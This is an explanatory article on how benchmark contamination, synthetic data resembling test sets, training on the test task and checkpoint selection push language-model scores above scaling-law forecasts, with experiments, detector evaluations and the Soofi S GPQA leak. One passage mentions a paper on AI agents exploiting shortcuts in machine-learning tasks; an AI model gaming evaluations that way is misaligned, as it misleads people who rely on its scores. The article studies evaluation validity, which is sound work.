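# How much benchmark contamination and benchmark-targeted training explain AI models scoring above forecast

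## What is a forecast residual, and how can targeted training produce one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Widely used benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have included MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions on general knowledge; GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021; and HumanEval, in which the model writes short computer programs.

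Benchmarks both measure progress in AI and influence its direction. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long period of scarce funding, and how a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Scores still influence which models people regard as stronger and which training recipes other developers copy, so developers have good reason to want high ones. People can also extrapolate from the scores of existing models to forecast what next year's models will be able to do. When a new model scores above the forecast, it may be more capable than expected, or it may only be better prepared for that particular test.

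### How forecasters predict a score

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains the base model to follow requests and work through problems.

A compute scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in pretraining. Researchers estimate compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter per token, with two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters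 and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

Against the logarithm of compute, scores tend to start near the level of guessing, climb, and level off towards a ceiling. A common formula for this shape is

score = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where y₀ is the floor, L the height of the climb, and a and b set where the climb happens and how steep it is. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit this form to thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. They aim the curve at the 98th percentile of scores, so that it marks what the best post-training achieves at a given compute and not what the average model does. At 10²⁴ FLOPs their curve gives 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

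Forecasters can check how far to trust such curves by fitting them to smaller models only, then comparing the predictions with larger models' actual scores. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports such a test on models of that period. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of overall performance on two large benchmarks were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Performance on individual tasks was less predictable.

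One weakness of the compute law is that developers differ in how much ability they get out of the same compute. Each model family (one developer's models of several sizes, trained by one recipe) therefore needs its own curve, often fitted to only three to five models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed an alternative, the observational scaling law. This is a relation, fitted across many released models, that predicts one benchmark score from a few general factors extracted from other benchmark scores. The paper used scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, and found that three weighted combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone.

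Within a family, these factors rise linearly with log compute, S ≈ θ log C + ν, where θ and ν differ from family to family and measure how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. The score on the target benchmark then follows the same S-shaped curve in the factors for every family. Ruan and colleagues used this curve to predict GPT-4's results on tests of multi-step computer tasks from the results of weaker models, without knowing how much compute GPT-4 had used.

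### The residual, and what it is relative to

A forecast residual is a model's actual benchmark score minus the score a scaling law predicted for it. It is positive when the model scores above the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster uses models from 2023 to fit a curve relating benchmark score to training compute, and the curve gives 27% at 10²² FLOPs, 50% at 10²³ and 73% at 10²⁴. A developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOPs, and it scores 81%. The residual is the actual score minus the forecast, or 81 − 73 = 8 points. The curve reaches 81% at about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the forecaster could also describe the surplus as equivalent to nearly tripling the compute.

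A second forecaster fits the same kind of curve to models from 2024, which needed only about a third as much compute to reach each score. Her curve predicts 82% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, so changing only the comparison group gives the same model a residual of −1.

The same thing happens with real models. Zhang and colleagues sorted models from a public leaderboard into four consecutive periods, ending in March 2025, and checked each period's curve against the next period's models. Each curve marked the 98th percentile, so about 2% of the newer models should have scored above it. On four of six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the curve, most clearly in the earliest comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) divided models at November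 2023 and found that the newer ones scored well above the older trend. They suggest that a model family's apparent compute efficiency may largely be preparation for the test.

Epoch AI found that errors grow the further a curve extrapolates, and that a curve fitted only to low-scoring models predicts a steep climb poorly. A single residual of 8 points, one order of magnitude beyond the data, is not much larger than the 6-point average error. Positive residuals across many models would be harder to dismiss.

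Older models in the comparison group may also have seen test questions. If they benefited as much as the new model did, the forecast curve already includes the inflation, and the residual is zero even though every score is too high. The residual therefore reflects how much targeting has grown since those models, rather than the total inflation.

An observational law can miss even more of the effect of targeted training, because its inputs are benchmark scores. If a developer trains for one benchmark, that score rises while the general factors hardly change, leaving a clear residual. Training for all the benchmarks raises the factors along with the target score, so the forecast rises too and much of the residual disappears. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for contamination.

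### Four routes to a higher score

Targeted optimization means raising a score by methods that depend on knowing the test. There are four such methods, and each has a parallel in school exams.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own test items, verbatim or reworded one for one, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because pretraining text comes largely from the web, where test items are sometimes posted with their answers, and filters that search for matching strings miss reworded items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found an unusually clear case by giving base models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test set, complete with reference solutions. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, in one case including a misspelling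 in the original, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. It is hard to explain how a model could reproduce long items word for word, when they were not in the prompt, unless it had trained on them. Failure to reproduce items is weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, since a model can benefit from training on a question it cannot recite.

Benchmark-adjacent data is training data that developers make or choose to resemble a benchmark without containing its items. It is like a tutor studying past papers and writing two hundred new problems in the same style for a pupil to work through. For GSM8K, the equivalent would be many newly generated word problems about shopping, wages and travel times, each needing a few arithmetic steps. Heavy use of such data is often called benchmaxxing. Its effect is hard to judge because the pupil does learn arithmetic from the tutor's problems. Some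 of the gain carries over to other mathematics, but some may be limited to questions in the exam's style.

Training on the test task means using knowledge about an evaluation task during training, such as its question format or type of problem, without using its test items. It is like a pupil practising how to fill in multiple-choice sheets without learning any new history. This can matter a great deal for a language model, because a base model may have learned a fact and still fail to pick the right letter out of four. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that smaller models strongly favour answering "A". Developers can correct such habits by mixing instructions and worked answers into the pretraining text, as the technical reports for several models released from late 2023 onwards describe, or by rewriting ordinary documents as questions and answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task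 familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) concludes that one model can outrank another because it has had more exposure to the task, not because it is more capable.

The last route is choosing data mixtures or checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) by benchmark score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count this as an implicit form of training on the test task, since a mixture may score best because it contains more text that looks like the test. They point out that Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials of this sort.

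Choosing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score also inflates the result through luck. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest score would be about 2 points above their true accuracy on average. Checkpoints from one training run share much of their error, so the actual inflation is smaller. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, lists checkpoint selection as one possible reason why some models overperform on a benchmark without having seen its questions.

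Only contamination clearly breaks an accepted rule. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, calls training on the test set "the cardinal sin" of evaluation. Nobody in the field defends it, though many do it by accident. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task malpractice, because people want models that can answer questions and developers train them to do so. No general rule forbids training on benchmark-adjacent data either, though heavy use of it raises the suspicion that the score overstates the model's ability. Selection is less clear-cut. Textbook practice is to use one set of questions for making choices and a separate set for the final result, and *BAITBENCH* lists repeated querying of the same held-out test among the ways an evaluation goes wrong. Yet developers openly report tuning their data mixtures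 on public benchmarks. Whether a practice is permitted is of secondary importance to a forecaster, because permitted practices can change a score as much as forbidden ones.

### Fresh variants

A positive residual can also come from better data, better algorithms, a different evaluation setup or more compute at test time (letting the model reason for longer before it answers), even when developers haven't targeted the benchmark.

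One way to tell these causes from targeting is to give the model a fresh variant, a newly written test that imitates a public benchmark in style and difficulty and that the model cannot have seen. The standard example is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned to mirror GSM8K. The public–fresh gap is a model's score on the public benchmark minus its score on the fresh variant. If the model from the earlier example scores 81% on the public benchmark and 75% on the fresh variant, its gap is 6 points.

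That number is meaningful only if the two tests are equally hard and the evaluator uses the same prompts and marking for both, because either can change scores considerably. A gap of 6 points also doesn't necessarily account for 6 of the 8 points in the residual, because the older models may have had gaps of their own, which the curve would already include.

The routes also affect the gap differently. Leaked answers are of little direct use on new questions, and the luck of a well-chosen checkpoint does not carry over to them, so the gap should include almost all of the gain from either. The gap includes the gain from benchmark-adjacent data to the extent that what the model learned from that data is narrow. It may include none of the gain from training on the test task, because a fresh variant of a multiple-choice benchmark is still multiple-choice, and a model that has practised the format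 keeps its advantage.

A model can thus have a small gap between its public and fresh test scores even when much of its large residual comes from test preparation. The gap on any one fresh variant is therefore too narrow a measure for forecasters, who need to know what share of the points by which a model beat its forecast would disappear on a test its developers could not have targeted.

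## How much does a score rise when test questions are in the training data?

A leaked question raises a model's score only if the model recalls the answer and would otherwise have got the question wrong. Suppose that a share q of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, that the model recalls the answer to a leaked question with probability m, and that it would have solved a share p of the questions without the leak. Contamination then raises the score by

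inflation = q × m × (1 − p).

If 20% of the questions leaked (q) and the model recalls 80% of those (m), the leak removes q × m, or 16%, of the errors the model would otherwise have made. A model that would have scored 60% gains 6.4 points (16% of 40), and one that would have scored 95% gains 0.8 points (16% of 5).

The 0.8 points still matter for forecasting because scaling curves flatten near the top, where a small rise in score looks like the result of a large increase in compute. The table below applies the same leak to the example curve from the previous section.

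| Score without the leak | Score with the leak | Inflation | Apparent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.2% | 11.2 points | 3.1 times |
| 60% | 66.4% | 6.4 points | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 83.2% | 3.2 points | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 95.8% | 0.8 points | 1.5 times |

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard for the model as the rest, and that the model is as likely to recall the answer to a question it can't solve as to one it can. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, the questions people copy around the web may be the easiest ones, in which case a leak adds less than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that a recalled answer is always marked correct, and that training on leaked questions doesn't change the model's score on the others. If the model learns something general from the leaked solutions, its score rises more than the formula predicts,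 but part of the rise is real ability.

Developers can estimate q by searching their training data. To find m, they need a controlled experiment that compares models trained with and without known questions.

### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with MATH in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. MATH's test set has 5,000 competition problems, and the model has to write out a solution rather than choose from options. The team pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, always using 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

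With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen MATH. With around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to about the maximum. The whole test set had leaked, so q was 1 throughout, and m rose from almost 0 to almost 1.

A hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's. An accidental leak would rarely reach that share. The threshold may well be lower for commercial models, because they are far larger, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from any given number of copies. This works against the rule that stronger models gain less from a leak because they have fewer errors to correct. If a stronger model is also larger, it may recall more of the leaked answers.

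The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when it kept the wording but changed the numbers. In both cases, scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero. The models had therefore memorized particular texts rather than learned mathematics from them. But models this small solve almost no competition problems anyway, so the test is weak evidence about whether a more capable model could learn something useful from the same solutions.

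### Why one copy can beat the "irreducible error"

The team also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts each token of the benchmark's reference solutions. For each number of copies they fitted a scaling law of the form

loss = E + k × C^(−α),

where C is pretraining compute and E, k and α are fitted constants. As compute grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves E, which researchers call the irreducible error. For the uncontaminated models E was 3.594. A loss of that size means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely ones. Yet almost all the contaminated models had a loss below 3.594, including those trained on a single copy. With 316 copies, the fitted E was only 0.0347.

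This is possible because the error is irreducible only for models that learn from the uncontaminated text. There are many ways to word a correct solution, and a model can't learn from other web pages which one the benchmark's author chose. A model that has trained on the solution itself can memorize the exact wording, and so can predict tokens it couldn't predict from general mathematical knowledge alone.

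Taken literally, the result means that adding one copy of the test set to the training data lowers loss more than infinite compute would. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this assumes the fitted curve holds indefinitely. They fitted it to models spanning only about a hundredfold range of compute, so the lowest loss achievable with clean data could be a good deal lower than the curve implies. The drop in loss also did not raise the score, and models with one copy of MATH in their training data still solved almost none of its problems. This level of contamination would therefore put a model's loss far below forecast but leave its percentage of correct answers in line with forecast.

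### What happens after the leak

Developers usually keep training a model long after it has seen any given document. To test how this affects a leak, the team trained some models for up to 16 times longer on fresh text. The extra text lowered the loss of uncontaminated models but raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones, because the leaked copies now made up a smaller share of the data. The extra training began to raise the loss at 32 leaked copies in the 34-million-parameter models and at one copy in the 93-million-parameter models.

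Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) also had mixed effects. The team fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems, which are separate from the test problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases, so even the contaminated models were usually learning some mathematics. They were also forgetting the memorized solutions, and in small models the forgetting affected the test loss more.

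The gain from contamination also depends on temperature, a setting the evaluator chooses that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56. At temperature 1, models with little contamination scored roughly half as high as at temperature 0, while models trained on 1,000 copies of the test scored about a fortieth as high, which wiped out their advantage.

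Random sampling disrupts recall of long solutions the most. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A longer solution gives the model more chances to make a mistake. For example, a model that has a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly and can't recover from a mistake would get through 100 tokens 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Multiple-choice benchmarks offer little of this protection against memorization because the model only has to recall one letter.

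Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used evaluation program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong, and they worked with the program's developers to fix the error in 2025. A forecaster comparing scores from before and after the fix could mistake the difference for progress or contamination.

### Questions that nobody could work out

When a model answers an ordinary test question correctly, it is hard to tell whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 groups of programming tasks whose answers cannot be worked out. Each task gives the model a meaningless code and four plausible values to insert into a database query or a short Python program. An invented register links each code to one of the four values, and only that value makes the query or program pass every hidden test. A model that hasn't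 seen the register can only guess, so it should score 25%.

Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. One adapter in each pair trained on the register entries for half of the tasks, and the other trained on the entries for the remaining half. Singh could therefore test every task with an adapter that had seen its entry and with one that hadn't. This rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier, a constant worry when researchers compare questions that leaked into real training data with questions that didn't.

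Without the entry in the training data, accuracy was between 24.65% and 25.01%. With it, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gained 3.22 points on database queries and 7.20 on Python, and Google's Gemma 4 31B gained 10.66 and 4.26. Because every entry had leaked to one of the adapters and p was about 0.25, m is each gain divided by 0.75. That puts m between 4% and 14%, even though each entry appeared 64 times in the training data. These figures depend on the settings, including how strongly the adapter could influence the model, and on a single training run per adapter. They are good evidence that exposure alone raises scores, but there is no reason to expect gains of the same size on another benchmark.

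Singh's models still gained 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.80 to 5.60 points on tasks with a restructured database or program. They needed only to connect a code with a short value, and that connection stayed the same in every version. Rewording removed the whole effect in the MATH experiment because the models there had to reproduce a full solution from a question that no longer matched the one they had memorized. If a score does not fall when an evaluator rewords the questions, the model may still have seen the answers, particularly when the answers are short.

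### Contamination in reasoning models

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated several reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They trained the models on half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, mostly of competition mathematics, along with worked solutions from a more advanced model.

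Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an Alibaba model that had not yet had reasoning training. Fine-tuning it on clean reasoning examples raised its average score by about 11 points, to 38.41%. Including the leaked questions as well raised the average another 8.82 points, to 47.23%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.25% without the leaked questions and 40.68% with them. Some of the difference may come from real learning, since the leaked questions came with good solutions to hard problems.

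Further training on clean questions did not undo the gain. After a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.55%, about 5 points above the clean model's 40.53% after the same training. Leaking the questions only during reinforcement learning made no significant difference, at least over the short training runs in the study. In that case the model saw the questions and received rewards, but never saw a worked solution.

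Wang and colleagues also contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, as a last step before release. The table gives the average scores they report. The last column is the rise in score divided by the model's error rate before contamination, which equals q × m under the formula.

| Model | Before | After | Rise | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B (a training checkpoint) | 42.47% | 47.25% | 4.78 points | 8% |
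| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.38% | 60.14% | 11.76 points | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.42% | 57.10% | 2.68 points | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.83% | 69.24% | 9.41 points | 23% |

The model with the highest starting score gained the second most, so a high starting score isn't enough to conclude that a leak had little effect. The formula implies a smaller gain for a stronger model when recall is equal, but recall varied here by a factor of about four.

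### How well detectors work

A way to test finished models for contamination would help forecasters. Most detectors look for signs that a model is more familiar with the leaked questions than with others of the same kind, such as higher probabilities assigned to the text of its answers. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on models for which they knew exactly which questions had leaked.

Several detectors worked reasonably well on a model that had just been fine-tuned on leaked questions, though the best one assumes access to data similar to the model's training data, which outsiders seldom have. Reinforcement learning, even on only clean questions, then weakened the signal that the more successful detectors relied on, and longer training weakened it further. Almost all the detectors did little better than guessing on models that were already good at reasoning before the team contaminated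 them.

The reason seems to be that these models also became more confident about unseen questions that resembled the leaked ones. A detector that compares leaked and unseen questions from the same benchmark then finds little difference between them. This also suggests that a leak can affect a model much as benchmark-adjacent data does, by preparing it for a whole type of question. The formula's estimate of the effect would then be wrong, because it leaves out gains on questions that did not leak.

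A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. Searching the training data is a better check when the developer publishes it.

### The Soofi S leak

Soofi S is an open German–English model with about 32 billion parameters, built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. In July 2026, the team disclosed that its training data had included reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The team had also been reporting the model's results on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It learned of the problem from outsiders who had inspected the published data.

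Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trace the leak to a labelling problem. For the last main phase of pretraining, the team built a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Using a benchmark's training portion is common practice, but some benchmarks are meant only for evaluation and come as a single file labelled "train" or "validation". The team's software selected files by label, so it included the test questions of four such benchmarks. The team used only one of the four, GPQA, to evaluate the model.

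The paraphrased dataset made up about 0.05% of that phase's data, and GPQA was only a fraction of it. During the phase, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the data, and it was no larger than the gains on some other benchmarks, so nobody watching the scores would have had reason to suspect a leak. Before the discovery, the team had credited the strong GPQA result mainly to the large amount of reasoning data in the same phase, a sensible explanation that may still be partly true.

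Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is a rough baseline for Soofi S, which copies its architecture and differs mainly in training data. Nemotron scored 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond, 9.6 points below Soofi S. If every question leaked and the leak explains the whole difference, the formula gives a recall rate of about 15%. But the models' legitimate training data also differed, so the leak could have added more or less than 9.6 points.

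The team withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated its averages without them. Soofi S's lead over Nemotron fell by two-thirds on the English average, from 1.8 points to 0.6, but grew on the German average from 4.2 points to 4.6. Soofi S had led by 4.5 points on the German version of GPQA-Diamond, so removing that benchmark alone would have slightly reduced the German lead. The recalculation must therefore have changed something else as well, and the drop in the English lead is not a reliable measure of GPQA's contribution. The team also withdrew a separate group of "held-out" benchmarks, on which Soofi S had led Nemotron by 6.7 points in English, because the group included GPQA.

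Droste and colleagues now check each dataset against a list of the portions that its creators intended for training. They also search the final training data for word sequences that match test questions. The list addresses the cause of the leak, but the search could easily have missed these reworded questions. Neither check shows what Soofi S would have scored without the leak. To find that out, the team would have to repeat the contaminated phase with clean data, and that phase accounted for about a quarter of the model's pretraining tokens.

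## Can training data with no test question in it raise a score as much?

The Soofi S leak involved reworded copies of real test questions. A developer could remove all of these copies and still train on thousands of new questions of the same type. Experiments from 2026 show that training on such new questions can raise a score as much as training on the test questions themselves, although the effect varies a lot between benchmarks.

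### What text filters miss

When developers search their training data for word sequences from a benchmark, they can miss reworded questions, translations, and different problems with the same solution steps. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "A baker sells 12 rolls for $6. How much do 30 rolls cost?" A search for shared runs of eight words would find a web page that quotes it. The search would miss "Six dollars buys a dozen rolls at the bakery. What is the price of thirty?", which shares no two consecutive words with the original. It would also miss a German translation, or a problem about the price of tyres that takes the same two steps. Searching for shorter runs doesn't help much, because phrases like "how much do" appear in many unrelated texts.

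The rewording and the translation are still contamination, since someone made them from the test question. Soft contamination means that the training data contains items that match test items in meaning or type, even though nobody copied them from the test. The tyre problem would be an example if its author had never seen the benchmark.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by a language model, can be designed to resemble a test set. To get more practice questions, developers often show a model an existing question and ask for another like it. The prompt in *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) requires a new multiple-choice question of similar difficulty in the same field and subfield, and forbids paraphrasing the original. In *Autodata* (2026), AI agents write the questions, and their instructions include sample questions so that the new ones match the expected difficulty and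 format.

Neither method has to start from test questions. A developer can start from a benchmark's official training portion, and the resulting data will still resemble the test set if the benchmark's creators wrote both portions the same way. The ban on paraphrasing also removes the shared wording that a text filter detects.

### The Inflation Score

Benchmark-adjacent data can teach a model real skills as well as inflate its score. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, separate the two effects with a second test. This is a held-out set, meaning questions kept out of training, and the team matched it to the benchmark in the capability it requires. Their Inflation Score is

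Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀),

where B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks a model trained with the extra data, and 0 marks the baseline trained without it.

Suppose the baseline scores 60% on the benchmark and 57% on the held-out set, and the model with extra data scores 75% and 64%. The gap grows from 3 points to 11, so the Inflation Score is 8. The other 7 points of the 15-point benchmark gain also appeared on the held-out set.

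Subtracting the baseline's gap corrects for differences in difficulty between the two tests. If the held-out questions are 3 points harder for both models, the difference cancels out. It cancels less well when one of the scores is close to 100%, because the gap has little room to grow.

Using this measure, Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-adjacent synthetic data can inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set. This was a controlled experiment, and a typical developer's synthetic data may inflate scores much less. But a developer could truthfully report that its training data contains no test questions and still have a score as inflated as if it had trained on them.

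The team also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM to find out what the models had learned. Factory-GSM keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. For example, a problem about a woman who eats some of her eggs and sells the rest might become one about a plant that scraps some of its parts and ships the rest. A model that can do the arithmetic should be able to solve both. The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they had learned shortcuts that depend on how GSM8K problems usually look.

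Thankaraj and colleagues then audited 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found similar patterns. The audit is weaker evidence than the experiments because outsiders can rarely compare a released model with a version trained without the synthetic data. They therefore can't easily rule out that other differences between the models caused the patterns.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

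Soft contamination can also arise without anyone trying to imitate a benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. Their revision, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), updates some of the figures and adds experiments.

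The team searched about 260 gigabytes of text, comprising 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, even when they share no words. For each test question, they selected 100 texts from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model judged whether each text was equivalent to the test question, and a stronger model rechecked the positive results. The researchers also labelled 190 cases by hand to check the automated judgements.

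They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. One MBPP exercise is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat list. Olmo 3's data includes a function that does this by a different method, with different variable names and its own comments. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so whoever wrote the function may never have heard of MBPP.

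The share depends on how much text the team examined. If they had looked only at the closest match for each CodeForces problem, they would have found equivalents for 28.4%. A search of all the pretraining data would probably find more than 75.9%. The share also depends on how strictly the judge defines equivalence, and the hand check found some doubtful cases in which one problem contained the other.

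The team found no equivalents for MuSR's murder mysteries, long stories in which the model has to work out which of two suspects is guilty. But for ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 49.5% of the puzzles, including at least 70% of those on grids of four by four or larger. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. That is hard to establish from the scores, because the previous stage had added 10.4 points without any copies in its data. Reinforcement learning might have added 4.5 points without them too.

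Finding equivalents does not show how much they raised the model's scores. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent, and they are also the problems the model is most likely to solve without help. As with Soofi S, only retraining on clean data would measure the effect directly.

### What fine-tuning on equivalents did

Spiesberger and colleagues instead fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. They trained it on exact copies of the questions in some runs and on equivalents made for the experiment in others. MuSR's creators had generated each mystery from a logic tree of facts about the suspects, so the team could write new stories from the same tree, or change facts that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they used combinations of rewording, shuffling the clues and swapping categories, such as shapes for colours.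 For MBPP, they had a model write different Python solutions that passed the original tests. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, supplied worked reasoning for Olmo 3 to learn from.

Fine-tuning did not include the untrained half of the questions in any form, so any gain on them had to come from training on other questions of the same type. The team also tested each model on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

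| Training data | Score before | Trained half | Untrained half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, equivalents with the most changes | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
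| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on equivalents of half the questions raised the score on the other half by 21.9 points, as much as training on exact copies raised the score on the copied questions. This may be because the mysteries all follow the same pattern. Each suspect has some combination of means, motive and opportunity, and a model that learns to check for these can do so in every story. Part of the gain may also come from imitating the stronger model's reasoning, which a developer might reasonably count as real progress.

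On ZebraLogic, rewording the puzzles had almost no effect on either half. Applying all three kinds of change at once lowered the score to about 28% on both halves, perhaps because the puzzles and the worked reasoning had become too different from the test.

The MBPP result is harder to interpret. The untrained half gained 7.2 points, but the before and after scores each have a standard error of about 3.4 points. According to the first version of the paper, Olmo 3 also scored about 6 points higher on the untrained half than on the other half before any fine-tuning. The "score before" in the table covers both halves together, so this difference could account for about 3 of the 7.2 points.

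### A smaller dose

Fine-tuning only on benchmark questions is an extreme case, so the team ran a second experiment with a mix of training data based on their finding that, for MBPP, roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given test question. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the process with 5% of the examples replaced by equivalents of half the MuSR mysteries.

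| Base model | Gain over clean fine-tuning, trained half | Gain over clean fine-tuning, untrained half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These are large gains for 500 examples. The first version of the study found a smaller gain on the untrained half for Olmo 3 and none for Qwen3, and called the evidence mixed. The revision tested each question 20 times and added a third model, so its more consistent results deserve more weight.

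The dose is realistic for MBPP, because simple programming exercises are common on the web. It is not realistic for MuSR, because murder mysteries generated from logic trees are much less common, and the team had found no natural equivalents of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. MuSR also seems unusually easy to practise for, so natural equivalents of MBPP probably add much less than 10 points to an MBPP score.

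The clean version of Olmo 3 scored only 51.0% on the untrained half, about what it would get by guessing between two suspects. Training on the equivalents may have taught the model how to approach this kind of task, in which case part of the gain would come from training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues account for that effect by fine-tuning all the models in a comparison on the same task data.

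Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that soft contamination has increased, which would push newer models above forecast. Training datasets have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, and developers now often produce rewordings on purpose. The researchers describe recent benchmark gains as a mixture of real improvement and accumulated test-like data, but their experiments don't show how much each contributed.

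### Similarity is a poor guide

Several results suggest that filtering with embeddings would not work well for removing all the data that inflates a score, even if embeddings can find equivalents of test questions that text filters miss.

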